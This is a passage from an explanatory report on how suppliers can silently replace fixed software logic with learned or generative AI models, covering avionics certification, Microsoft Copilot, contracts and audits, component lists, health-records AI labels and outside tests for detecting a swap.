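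Mechanics could reverse the installation of a frozen neural network in the same way, since its parameters would have a part number too. A customer using a hosted model could return to the old version only if the host had kept it running.

### Rules for learned components

EASA's concept paper on machine learning adds steps to ordinary software development for managing data, training a model and verifying the result. Developers must estimate how well the model's performance will carry over to unseen data, and show that it behaves stably across the conditions it is meant for. The paper is guidance and does not replace DO-178C. Christensen and colleagues report that by August 2026 EASA was consulting on a third issue of the paper, which extends the scope from machine learning to AI in general. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is also moving towards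 separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. Research for regulators has concentrated on fixed models. A NASA report on the evidence needed for certification deals mainly with neural networks frozen after training.

EUROCAE and SAE International are developing a joint standard to address the gap in DO-178C, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE (2025) opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, and in a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in August 2026. The EUROCAE committee's work plan schedules supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement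 learning (training by trial and error) for mid-2027.

Until regulators recognise such a standard, a developer has to agree with them on what evidence is sufficient. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have fitted some learned components, such as one that reads runway signs, into the existing process up to level C, but conclude that conventional methods are not enough at levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so.

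### No documented silent swap in certified avionics

The public documents examined here contain no case of a supplier secretly replacing validated fixed logic in certified avionics with a learned model. The search was not systematic, so such a case may exist. The ACAS Xu researchers published their methods and failures, and in 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented".

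Secretly replacing the software in a flight-control computer with a learned model would be hard. The supplier would have to explain parameters that trace to no requirement, and the new program would need a new entry in the configuration index. A supplier could falsify these records or classify the change as minor, but either would leave evidence that an investigator could find. The controls are much weaker for level E software, which has no effect on safety, because DO-178C sets no objectives for it. The standard generally doesn't apply to airlines' office software.

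## Office and business software: generative functions delivered by routine update

No regulator certifies spreadsheet programs, and many companies let their suppliers update office software automatically. Microsoft has added generative functions called Copilot to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. It announced most of them, and in Excel it kept the existing formulas, so SUM still adds up a column. But the announcements go to administrators, and a manager who relies on a figure in a workbook may never see them.

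### How a new function reaches an office worker

Some functions arrive as updates to the programs on people's computers. On the Current Channel, one of several update schedules, Microsoft releases features as soon as they are ready, usually at least once a month but on no set date. A small percentage of users get them first, so two colleagues may have different features on the same day. Copilot's models run on remote servers, so they can change without an update to the program.

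In April 2026 Microsoft introduced a new release system, starting with Copilot. *Modernizing Change Management for Microsoft 365 Customers* (Barber, 2026) describes three groups of users. "Frontier" users try previews, "Standard" users get features on general release, and "Deferred" users get them later. According to Microsoft (2026), Standard is the default and the deferral lasts 30 days.

A company could put ten testers in the Standard group and everyone else in Deferred, which would give the testers a month to find problems. European regulators want drug makers to negotiate a similar chance to test new versions. But Microsoft decides which features customers can defer, and a customer can't defer one feature and accept the rest. Smaller changes reach both groups at the same time, and some changes apply to the whole organisation at once, regardless of group.

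A company can turn off some functions, though not always separately. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* states that administrators can't turn off Copilot in Excel independently of the wider Copilot Chat service.

### What administrators hear, and when

Microsoft announces changes mainly through its Message center, a feed for administrators. It promises at least 30 days' notice of major updates that require action, which can include a new service with its default settings turned on. However, Microsoft's *What's new in Message center* describes a switch in April 2026 to "launch-day announcements instead of early notifications". Barber likewise says the new system replaces 30-day notification posts, at first only for Copilot. Customers therefore can't assume they will get a month's warning of a new Copilot function.

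Warning times varied even before the switch. Microsoft (2025) announced a menu for choosing how long Copilot should reason on 4 December 2025, the day after the rollout began. On 9 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told customers that Copilot could now use models running on OpenAI's own servers. The setting was initially off, but Microsoft would turn it on for eligible customers 15 days later unless an administrator opted out.

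Since April, posts have had sections on default settings and on how AI uses customer data. These should help a careful reader, but one administrator complained in a comment on Barber's article that the posts contained "a lot of words which do not say anything". Barber replied that Microsoft drafts posts with AI and that people still review every one.

Most administrators can read the Message center, but the "compliance administrator" role doesn't include access, even though it might seem the obvious one to assess a new model. Posts usually expire 30 days after the period they cover. An outside archive keeps old versions, but a company should save its own copies if it wants to know later what its staff could have known.

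### A new model in the same agent

In March 2026 Microsoft changed the model behind *declarative agents*, versions of Copilot that customers set up with instructions for a particular job. According to a copy of the notice in itelio's *Copilot extensibility*, customers' agents moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at different times over about two weeks. The old model was also generative, so the change did not replace fixed-rule software.

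Microsoft warned that some behaviour might vary slightly and advised customers to check their most important uses, for example their top five to ten prompts. That check would catch an agent that had stopped working but would miss many rarer faults. If the new model mishandled one request in 20, an agent would still have about a 60 percent chance of passing ten randomly chosen prompts.

Microsoft gave customers of Copilot Studio, a tool for building more elaborate agents, longer to prepare for another change. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they had from 30 April to 30 May 2026 to test their agents when Microsoft replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6. They could then postpone the move once, by 30 days. That is far more notice than NEDA says it had. Still, a customer that found a serious problem after the deadline could not simply reinstall the old version, whereas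 airlines did so with the A320's computers.

In Excel, users with certain subscriptions can choose between Claude and GPT models or let Copilot pick, and the choice lasts only until they close the program. Two accountants who give Copilot the same workbook and request may therefore get answers from different models without realising it.

### Excel's COPILOT function

In August 2025 Microsoft released a preview of a function that let users call a language model from a spreadsheet formula. When a user typed `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)`, the function sent the instruction and the contents of the cells to a hosted model and put the answers in the grid.

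Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* recommended using the function where "deterministic accuracy is not required" and keeping ordinary formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". It also advised against using the function for financial reports, legal documents and other high-stakes work. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, said the first condition ruled out "just about any calculation in Excel".

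In an earlier edition of the help page, Microsoft called the function non-deterministic and warned that it might return different results on recalculation. In both editions, Microsoft named the model, gpt-4.1-mini, with its date, and warned that it would change the model and that results could change "even with the same arguments". It advised users who wanted to keep an answer to copy it and paste it back as a fixed value.

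That disclosure is good for the person writing the formula, but much less useful to a colleague who opens the workbook a month later, sees a column of plausible labels and has no reason to look up the help page. Pasting the answers as values stops them changing, but it also removes the formula, so the colleague can no longer see where the labels came from.

Excel's COPILOT function never reached general release. On 13 August 2026, Microsoft announced in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* that it would withdraw the function on 14 September, and recommended the Copilot side pane instead. Office Watch complained in *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* that Microsoft had not made clear what would happen to formulas already in people's workbooks.

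Copilot can edit a workbook directly from the side pane. If it writes an ordinary formula, the formula will give the same answer every time, and anyone can click on the cell to read it. But if Copilot writes the labels itself, a reader can't tell from the cell how it chose them. itelio's *Microsoft Excel* describes a feature that creates categories for a column of text and assigns each entry to one. Microsoft planned to release the feature in July 2026, with no setup required. It still advises against using Copilot in Excel for decisions in finance, law or medicine.

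### Illustration: 10,000 invoices

The following example is invented, and its error rates are assumptions, not measurements of any product.

A company has to sort 10,000 invoices into repairs and new equipment. The difference matters because accountants usually deduct a repair from this year's profit but spread the cost of equipment over several years. A formula searches each description for words such as "repair" and "service". It sorts 9,300 invoices correctly and gets the same 700 wrong every time.

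An employee then replaces the formula with a language model, which gets 9,700 entries right. On a second run with the same data, about 200 of its answers, or 2 percent, are different.

| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the first run | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong on the second run | The same 700 | About 300 |
| Entries that differ between the runs | 0 | About 200 |

If 100 of the model's right answers become wrong and 100 wrong answers become right, its error count stays the same, and a report of "97 percent accurate" is true both before and after the change. Category totals can also change little when the model reclassifies many invoices. If every invoice is for €500, and 104 move from repairs to equipment while 96 move the other way, the model has reclassified €100,000 of invoices, but each total has changed by only €4,000.

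An auditor who reruns a random sample of 25 invoices has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing any difference. With 150 invoices, the chance is about 95 percent. If the auditor finds a difference, the company can't say which answer it used in its accounts unless it kept the first set of answers.

The company might still prefer the model, since it makes fewer than half as many mistakes. It could run the model once, save the answers with the date, the instruction and the model's version, and then classify only new invoices. This would make the accounts traceable even though the classification isn't repeatable. A person would still have to check the invoices that matter most, because the saved answers could be wrong.

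### Who knew about Copilot

In this example, the employee, not Microsoft, made the substitution. The documents described here don't show Microsoft replacing an existing Excel formula with a model. Microsoft generally told customers about the functions it added, but people further removed from the administrator receive less disclosure.

| Party | What they could learn | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
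| The customer's administrators | The new function, its default setting and often the model's name | Warning in time to test it |
| The employee using Copilot | That Copilot is generative, and Microsoft's advice on when not to use it | Which model answered, if Copilot picked it |
| A manager or auditor reading the workbook | Whatever the employee tells them | That a model produced the figures or labels |
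| A regulator | Usually nothing, since office software needs no approval | Any change, unless it affects a regulated use |

A company can close the gap in the third row itself by requiring staff to mark any column that a model filled in.

### The Australian case over subscription plans

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how the company presented Copilot to households. With Copilot, the annual price of a Personal plan rose 46 percent, from A$109 to A$159, and that of a Family plan rose 29 percent, from A$139 to A$179 (Neilson, 2025, *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*).

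The ACCC alleges that from 31 October 2024 Microsoft told subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. It says this misled about 2.7 million customers, because they could have kept their old features at the old price on a "Classic" plan without Copilot. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that the ACCC told the court that hiding this plan "minimised the number of consumers opting out of AI integration".

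The ACCC accuses Microsoft of hiding how customers could avoid the AI, not of hiding the AI itself, which Microsoft gave as the reason for the price rise. Telling customers about a new model is less useful if they don't know they can refuse it.

Microsoft apologised after the ACCC sued, acknowledging that it could have been clearer, according to Digital Watch's *ACCC lawsuit triggers Microsoft’s rethink and apology on Copilot subscription communications*. It also offered subscribers a switch to the Classic plan with a refund. But it is contesting the allegations, which remain unproven, and had filed its defence by 20 July 2026, when Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) appeared. A week later, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into how Microsoft told customers about changes to the same plans. In *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA promises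 an update by the end of the year and stresses that it has made no finding.

### Agentforce: some steps go back to rules

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, moved part of its product toward fixed rules. Its Agentforce agents use language models to answer customers and carry out tasks. In October 2025 the company announced Agent Script, which lets people building an agent write fixed steps and conditions and leave the rest to the model.

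The news site The Information reported in December 2025 on why customers wanted this. Vivint, a home-security company, had told its AI agent to send a satisfaction survey after every customer conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't, for no reason that Vivint could find. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with a rule that always triggers the survey. A Salesforce executive said models began to skip instructions when given more than about eight, and another said confidence in language models had been higher a year earlier. Salesforce presented the scripts as a way to make agents predictable, and has kept language models in the product.

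The evidence is thin, resting largely on one named customer and a few executives' remarks. It includes no count of missed surveys or of tasks that customers have moved back to rules, and models have improved since. But Vivint's fix makes sense whatever the model's quality, because "send a survey after every conversation" requires no judgement. A better model would miss fewer surveys, but a rule can send every one at almost no cost.

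Vivint also knew it was using a language model, so it knew where to look when the surveys stopped. A customer whose supplier had replaced a survey rule with a model without saying so might have spent weeks checking its email server.

### What a contract can guarantee

Suppliers of online software usually reserve the right to change it, and they tend to promise notice of a product's end rather than of changes to it. Under its Modern Lifecycle Policy, for example, Microsoft promises at least 12 months' notice before it ends support for a product without a successor. The policy excludes free services and previews, so Microsoft could withdraw the COPILOT function in 32 days.

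A promise like that doesn't help if the product remains available but starts working differently. Suppose a supplier offers "automatic classification of invoices" and then replaces its rules with a language model. The customer still gets automatic classification, so the supplier has withdrawn nothing and may owe no notice. NEDA and Cass disagreed over an upgrade of this kind.

A customer that depends on repeatable answers should ask for a contract clause about the method the software uses to produce them. The clause could require the supplier to give 60 days' notice before it introduces a learned model or changes an existing one, to name the old and new versions, and to run both during that time. The customer would also need the right to stay on the old version or leave without penalty. Otherwise it could test the new version, find it worse and still have to accept it. A large bank might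 get such terms, but a small firm buying a standard subscription probably won't, and would do better to choose a product that lets it turn the model off.

For a hosted model, these terms also depend on the supplier's contract with the host. Microsoft says it keeps a public list of the outside companies that process customers' data and lets customers subscribe to updates. Customers can learn from the list that a new AI company has been added, but not that a company already on it has supplied a new model.

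### What a SOC 2 report covers

Many suppliers answer questions about their controls with a *SOC 2 report*, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security. The supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and *processing integrity*, which concerns whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time.

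A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. One of the security criteria concerns change control. To test it, the accountant typically picks a sample of changes and looks for the approvals and test records.

Suppose the invoice supplier replaced its rules in March. An engineer requested the change, a colleague tested it and a manager approved it. The accountant could examine that change and find nothing wrong, because the supplier followed its procedure. The accountant doesn't rerun the customer's 10,000 invoices, so the report would not mention the 200 answers that vary.

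A type 2 report should describe significant changes to the system during the period it covers, so a customer might learn about the new model from it. But the report comes out after that period ends, possibly many months after the swap. It may also leave out the controls of the company that hosts the model, as long as it identifies the service that company provides. The customer would then need the host's own report, which has the same limits.

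A SOC 2 report is still useful, because a customer has little reason to trust a supplier's promise of notice if the supplier can't show that anyone approves its changes. The customer can also ask whether the supplier classes a new model as a change that needs approval, since the supplier might treat it as a configuration setting.

### Bank models

Banks have to go further, because their supervisors expect them to validate models themselves. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for people independent of a model's developers to check its logic, data and results, and for the bank to keep monitoring it in use. It also applied to purchased models, for which a bank was supposed to obtain the supplier's test evidence, check the model against the bank's own results and plan for the supplier withdrawing it.

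In April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this with shorter, non-binding guidance, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers models from suppliers, but it leaves out generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules.

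Each exclusion makes sense on its own, but together they leave the invoice swap outside the guidance. The old formula is a deterministic rule, so it doesn't count as a model, and the language model that replaces it is excluded because it is generative. A bank could therefore make the change without validation being called for under the guidance. The guidance would probably apply if the bank instead installed an ordinary learned model to estimate the probability that each invoice was for equipment, even though a reviewer would find that model easier to test than the language model.

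The agencies still expect banks to control the risks of tools the guidance doesn't cover, so a sensible bank would validate the language model anyway. It would have to decide for itself how many invoices to test, how much variation between runs to accept, and what to do when the supplier changes the model.

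## Records of what is inside a product: component lists and model disclosures

A bank that has validated a language model needs to be able to check a month later that it is still running the same one. Aircraft builders have configuration records for this. Elsewhere the nearest equivalent is the *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Security teams use these lists to find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. A list can also reveal a substitution, but only if it covers the part the supplier replaced.

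### What a component list contains

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad set out the basic contents of a component list in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July. Nine fields describe the list itself, including its author, date and signature. Another eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, relationship to other components, hash and hash algorithm. A *hash* is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

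Suppliers should issue a new list with every release. For any field they leave blank, they should say whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it. This helps customers because a supplier that doesn't know which version of a component it ships can't have tested that version deliberately.

CISA's minimum fields apply to AI software, but none of them is specific to models. CISA lets a supplier leave out files that aren't code, and a learned model's parameters are data. A supplier could therefore list the program that runs a model, omit the parameters, and argue that the list was complete. For online services, CISA hasn't settled how often suppliers should deliver lists, because these services change often and a new list for each change could overwhelm both sides.

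### Fields for describing a model

The two widely used formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for models. Since 2023 CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models, with a "model card" that describes each model's task, architecture, training data, performance, intended users and limitations. It can also list an outside service and its address, which suits a hosted model. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has an AI profile that covers the type of model, how the developer trained it, its limitations and an assessment of its safety risk.

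The SPDX profile can also record performance results and the decision threshold used to measure them. If iRhythm's 2019 adjustment changed a threshold, an up-to-date record of the threshold could have shown the change, whereas an ordinary component list would probably have shown only a new version number. But most of the model fields in both formats are optional, so a customer has to ask for them.

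Government guidance on AI components is recent. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI component list. They include the model's name, version, producer and hash, the data used to train it, and the addresses of any outside services the system uses. The list should also give the date of the system's last update, counting updates to the model as well as to the code. If a company builds its model by further training someone else's, the list should identify the original model.

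The G7 list is meant for cybersecurity and has no element for the instructions a supplier gives a model or for evidence that the product works. The list's performance measures are things like uptime and resistance to attack. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary, though following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

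### What US law requires of connected medical devices

US law requires a component list for some medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that files for clearance or approval of such a device must give FDA a list of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components, and a plan for handling security flaws after the device goes on sale. It must also have processes for keeping the device secure.

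A model bought from another company would count as a commercial or off-the-shelf component. A model that the manufacturer trained itself fits the statute's wording less clearly, although FDA also asks for the manufacturer's own components in its guidance.

The statute entitles FDA, but not hospitals or patients, to see the list. FDA's cybersecurity guidance only recommends that manufacturers make the list available to users and keep it current, so a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it should require it in the purchase contract.

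The duty to send FDA a list also applies only when a company makes a filing. If a company today made a change like iRhythm's under a letter to file, FDA might still have only the list from the company's last filing. Section 524B makes it easier to see what was in a device when FDA reviewed it, but does much less to reveal later changes.

### A falls alert before and after

In an invented example, a hospital's electronic records system includes a tool that reads nurses' notes and labels patients as being at high or low risk of a fall. The program on the hospital's computers sends each note to the supplier's server, where 140 hand-written rules choose the label. The supplier later starts forwarding the notes from that server to a generative language model run by an AI company, and instructs the model to answer only "high" or "low".

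| Field | Supplier's record before | Supplier's record after | Hospital's list, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Rules engine | Language model | Falls program |
| Supplier | The records company | The AI company | The records company |
| Version | 3.4 | The model's name and date, if the AI company gives them | 5.2 |
| Hash | Calculated from the rules file | Unknown, because the supplier has no copy of the model | Calculated from the falls program |
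| Server address | The records company's server | The same server, then the AI company's | The records company's server |
| Instructions to the model | None | 300 words on how to label a note | No such field |
| Validated use | Adult wards, tested on 4,000 notes | None until someone repeats the tests | No such field |

Every field in the supplier's record changes. The hospital's list stays the same and is still accurate, because it describes the program installed at the hospital, which nobody has changed. The hospital still receives the same two labels, in the same format, from the same address.

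If the 140 rules had run on the hospital's own computers, the supplier would have had to release a new version of the program to remove them. The component list for that version would have shown that the rules engine was gone, and perhaps that the program contacted an unfamiliar server. To get the same protection for an online tool, the hospital needs a list that covers the supplier's server and everything that server calls.

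Even that list can go out of date. If the AI company later installs a new model under the old name, the supplier won't know to update its record. Under the G7 guidance, a supplier that can't get a version number should write "unknown", and the hospital could treat that as a reason not to buy.

The instructions are the easiest part to overlook. A supplier that gets complaints about too many alerts might add one sentence: "Mark a patient as high risk only if the note describes a previous fall." The model, its version and its address stay the same, but the tool stops flagging patients who are dizzy but haven't fallen. A supplier that wants to keep its instructions secret could give the hospital a hash of them, which wouldn't reveal the text but would show when it had changed. The hospital could then ask for new test results.

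### What hashes and signatures prove

SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, turns a file of any size into a 64-character value. Changing one letter in one of the 140 rules would produce a completely different value. The chance that two different files share a value by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so a matching hash is excellent evidence that a file is the one named in the record.

A hash alone doesn't show who supplied a file, since anyone who can swap the file may also be able to swap the hash published with it. The supplier can therefore add a digital signature, which is calculated from the hash using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

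Large models often consist of many files, so a signing tool has to cover them all. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that hashes each of a model's files and signs the set of hashes. A company that downloads a signed model can check that nobody altered the parameters during transfer.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because a supplier can sign a falls model that misses a third of the patients who later fall. It also doesn't show that the file is the latest version, because the signature on last year's file remains valid after the supplier finds a fault in it. If a supplier labels a learned model "rules engine 3.5" and signs it, the signature confirms where the file came from but not that the label is true.

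Suppliers can sign component lists too, with the same limitation. CISA says a signature assures the recipient that nobody has changed the list since its author signed it, but treats its accuracy and completeness as a separate matter. It suggests that customers use software to scan programs for unlisted components. The hospital could scan the falls program this way, but not a model on someone else's server.

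For a hosted model, the main difficulty is connecting the signed file to the answer. The AI company could publish a signed model but send the hospital's notes to a different, cheaper one. The hospital receives only the word "high" or "low", with no hash that identifies the model. Signing each answer would show the hospital who sent it, but not which model produced it.

Some processors can provide better evidence through *remote attestation*, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded. If that software checks the model's hash before running the model and signs each answer, a customer has reason to believe the named model produced the answer. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the software, and the host has to offer the service. Without attestation, an outsider can only look for signs of a swap in the answers.

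### The HTI-1 label for predictive tools

A component list identifies the parts of a product. The US health-records rule HTI-1 required something closer to a description of how a tool was built and how well it worked. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for electronic records software. Suppliers can choose whether to take part, but hospitals need certified software to join some Medicare programmes.

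Since 1 January 2025, suppliers of certified software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply as part of it. The main fields, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) and Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), cover:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, patients and users
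- its known risks and limits
- its training data and inputs
- how the developer validated it, including outside its own organisation
- how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

The supplier of the certified software has to keep this information current, even if another company made the model. The duty began on the same date, according to ONC (2023). Suppliers can mark some fields as unavailable, including the one on external validation. They also have to manage the risks of these tools.

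HTI-1 would have applied to the falls alert because its technology changed. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, gives ONC's definition of a predictive tool, which covers models that "derive relationships from training or example data", regardless of their purpose or risk. The 140 hand-written rules do not meet this definition, and a shorter set of fields applies to tools of that kind. The language model meets it, so the supplier would have had to write a full label once it made the swap, even though the hospital's program and the tool's purpose stayed the same.

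A nurse might never have opened that label, but a hospital committee that compared it with an earlier copy would have seen that the tool now had training data. The supplier would have had trouble filling in the label, because the AI company might not disclose what its model was trained on. Knowing about that difficulty would also have helped the hospital before it relied on the alert.

### The removal of the label

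The US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on 22 December 2025 (HHS, 2025). It would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, one of them to drop the label. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. The final rule still drops the label and the risk-management duty. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO.

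ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When it proposed the change, ONC also said that nobody had demonstrated the labels' clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the estimated saving for the whole rule, so the figure doesn't show what the labels cost.

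Most commenters on the label opposed removing it. In a letter to the agency, the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) pointed out that the requirement was the first federal transparency rule for predictive AI in certified health records, and that ONC wanted to drop it about a year after it began. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that sell records systems, broadly welcomed the final rule in a statement that didn't mention the label.

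The best objection is that ONC focused on clinicians, while some commenters said the labels were mainly for the people who buy and oversee a hospital's software. A purchasing committee may read a label once, before thousands of clinicians use the tool, so the number of clinicians who open the label at the bedside is a poor measure of its value. Still, the published objections described here don't include a case in which a hospital rejected a tool or noticed a swap because of a label. The requirement lasted less than two years, which left little time for such a case to occur.

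ONC's point about FDA is weaker. Many decision tools built into records systems are outside FDA's device review, as Nonalgorithmic notes, so neither agency will require their suppliers to describe the models. The nondiscrimination rule still applies, but a tool that misses patients' falls could comply with it by missing them equally often in every group of patients.

### Who should watch the model after installation

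From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 fields will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require them in purchase agreements and again with every model update. For the falls alert, the update requirement matters more, because a label supplied at purchase would describe the 140 rules.

Nonalgorithmic also says that no federal rule currently requires developers to monitor predictive tools in use. This claim is too broad, since makers of FDA-regulated devices must still investigate complaints and report serious injuries. But it holds for the many tools that FDA doesn't review, and a small hospital may not have the staff to monitor those tools itself.

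In October, Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians discussed what vendors owe health systems once an AI tool is running (Dyrda, 2026, *‘AI is a living organism’*). Both are chief medical information officers, who oversee how clinicians use software.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors have asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an interest in the outcome, since it would shift liability away from their members. The American Medical Association's November brief divides the work more evenly, giving separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations (Vaidya,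 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

The case for making developers responsible is strong when only they can see the change. In the falls example, the hospital can count missed falls, but it can't connect a rise in March to a swap in February unless the supplier tells it about the swap.

Hospitals can still keep their own record by logging each alert and what staff did about it. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, shows what such a log can reveal. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84 percent, so clinicians approved about 58 percent of the requests the AI had not. A component list could correctly identify every model in that system without showing how often clinicians disagreed with the AI.

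## Tests that reveal a swap from outside

A hospital can also test its falls alert without the supplier's help. The tool takes a nurse's note and returns "high" or "low". If the 140 fixed rules still choose the label, the same note should get the same label every time. The hospital can check this by sending some notes more than once, although a language model can pass the simplest checks.

### Repeat tests and replay tests

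In a repeat test, staff send the same note several times and compare the labels. If the labels differ while everything else the rules use stays the same, fixed rules alone did not produce them. Staff have to keep the dates and the patient's details fixed, because a rule that counts the days since admission could correctly change a label overnight.

A repeat test shows only how the tool behaves today. To compare that with the validated version's behavior, staff need a replay test. They save a set of notes with the labels that the validated version gave, send the notes again later and compare each new label with the saved one. The hospital has to save the labels before any swap because it has no copy of the 140 rules and can't work out afterwards what the old tool would have answered.

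Staff should compare the labels one by one, because an overall score can hide a change. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a large language model before and after *quantisation*, which stores the parameters less precisely to save money. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 78.2 to 77.8 percent, which few customers would notice.

### How many notes to send

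Suppose the supplier sends a share *p* of notes to a language model and leaves the rest to the rules. A randomly chosen note misses the model with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* notes all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of detection, that probability can be no more than 5 percent, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Share of notes that expose the model | Notes needed |
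|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that every note the model handles reveals the swap. This is doubtful for the falls alert, because the model and the rules will often choose the same label. If 1 percent of notes reach the model and it disagrees with the rules on one in 20 of those, only 0.05 percent of notes reveal the swap, and the hospital needs 5,990 notes. A chatbot is easier to test because a generated reply will almost never match a scripted one word for word.

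The notes must also be an independent random sample of what the tool receives in use. If the supplier sends only long notes to the model and the saved notes are all short, no number of them will reveal the swap. Similarly, if the hospital replays the same 299 notes every night and none of them reaches the model, the test will pass every time. With 4,000 saved notes, the hospital could send a different 30 each night and use up the set in about four months. It would take ten nights to reach 299, and if the test then revealed a swap, the hospital would have to recheck every label the tool gave in the meantime.

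A complete replacement is much easier to catch. Even if the model disagreed with the rules on only one note in 1,000, replaying all 4,000 notes would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch.

### Why matching answers can mislead

Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common came up only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have differed at least 92 percent of the time. A test that repeated a request and compared the full text of the answers would have revealed the model almost immediately.

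But each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and they first diverged at token 103. Two answers cut off at that token would have differed only about 1.6 percent of the time. The falls alert answers in one word, so the hospital would learn very little from repeating an ordinary note.

A supplier can also make a model's output fully repeatable, as Thinking Machines did by removing the effect of server load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work to offer repeatable output in SGLang, a program for running language models. A model set up this way would pass every repeat test, but a replay test would still reveal the swap on any saved note where the model's output differed from that of the old rules.

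Stored answers can defeat both tests. Some services save their answers and reuse them when the same or a similar question comes in again. If the supplier's server still holds labels from before the swap, a replay test could get the old rules' answers back and pass. To reduce this risk, staff can start by saving two versions of each note that differ only in a detail such as the bed number, and keep one unsent until the later test. But then they need to know that the rules ignore bed numbers, because they have no saved label for the unsent version.

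### Why different answers can mislead

A mismatch with a saved label shows that something changed, but the cause may not be a language model. The supplier may have added a 141st rule, or a fault may have cut off the end of the note. Hosted models have faults too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at the AI company Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to one of its Claude models.

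New hardware can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers can change with the number and version of the processors running it, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

Rewording a note can help to identify the cause. Suppose the old tool labelled "unsteady on her feet" as high risk because one of its rules contained the word "unsteady", but labelled "keeps grabbing the furniture" and the misspelling "unstaedy" as low risk. If the tool now labels all three as high risk, the supplier might have added two rules, but a language model is the more likely explanation. This test also works only if staff saved the old tool's labels for the reworded and misspelled notes.

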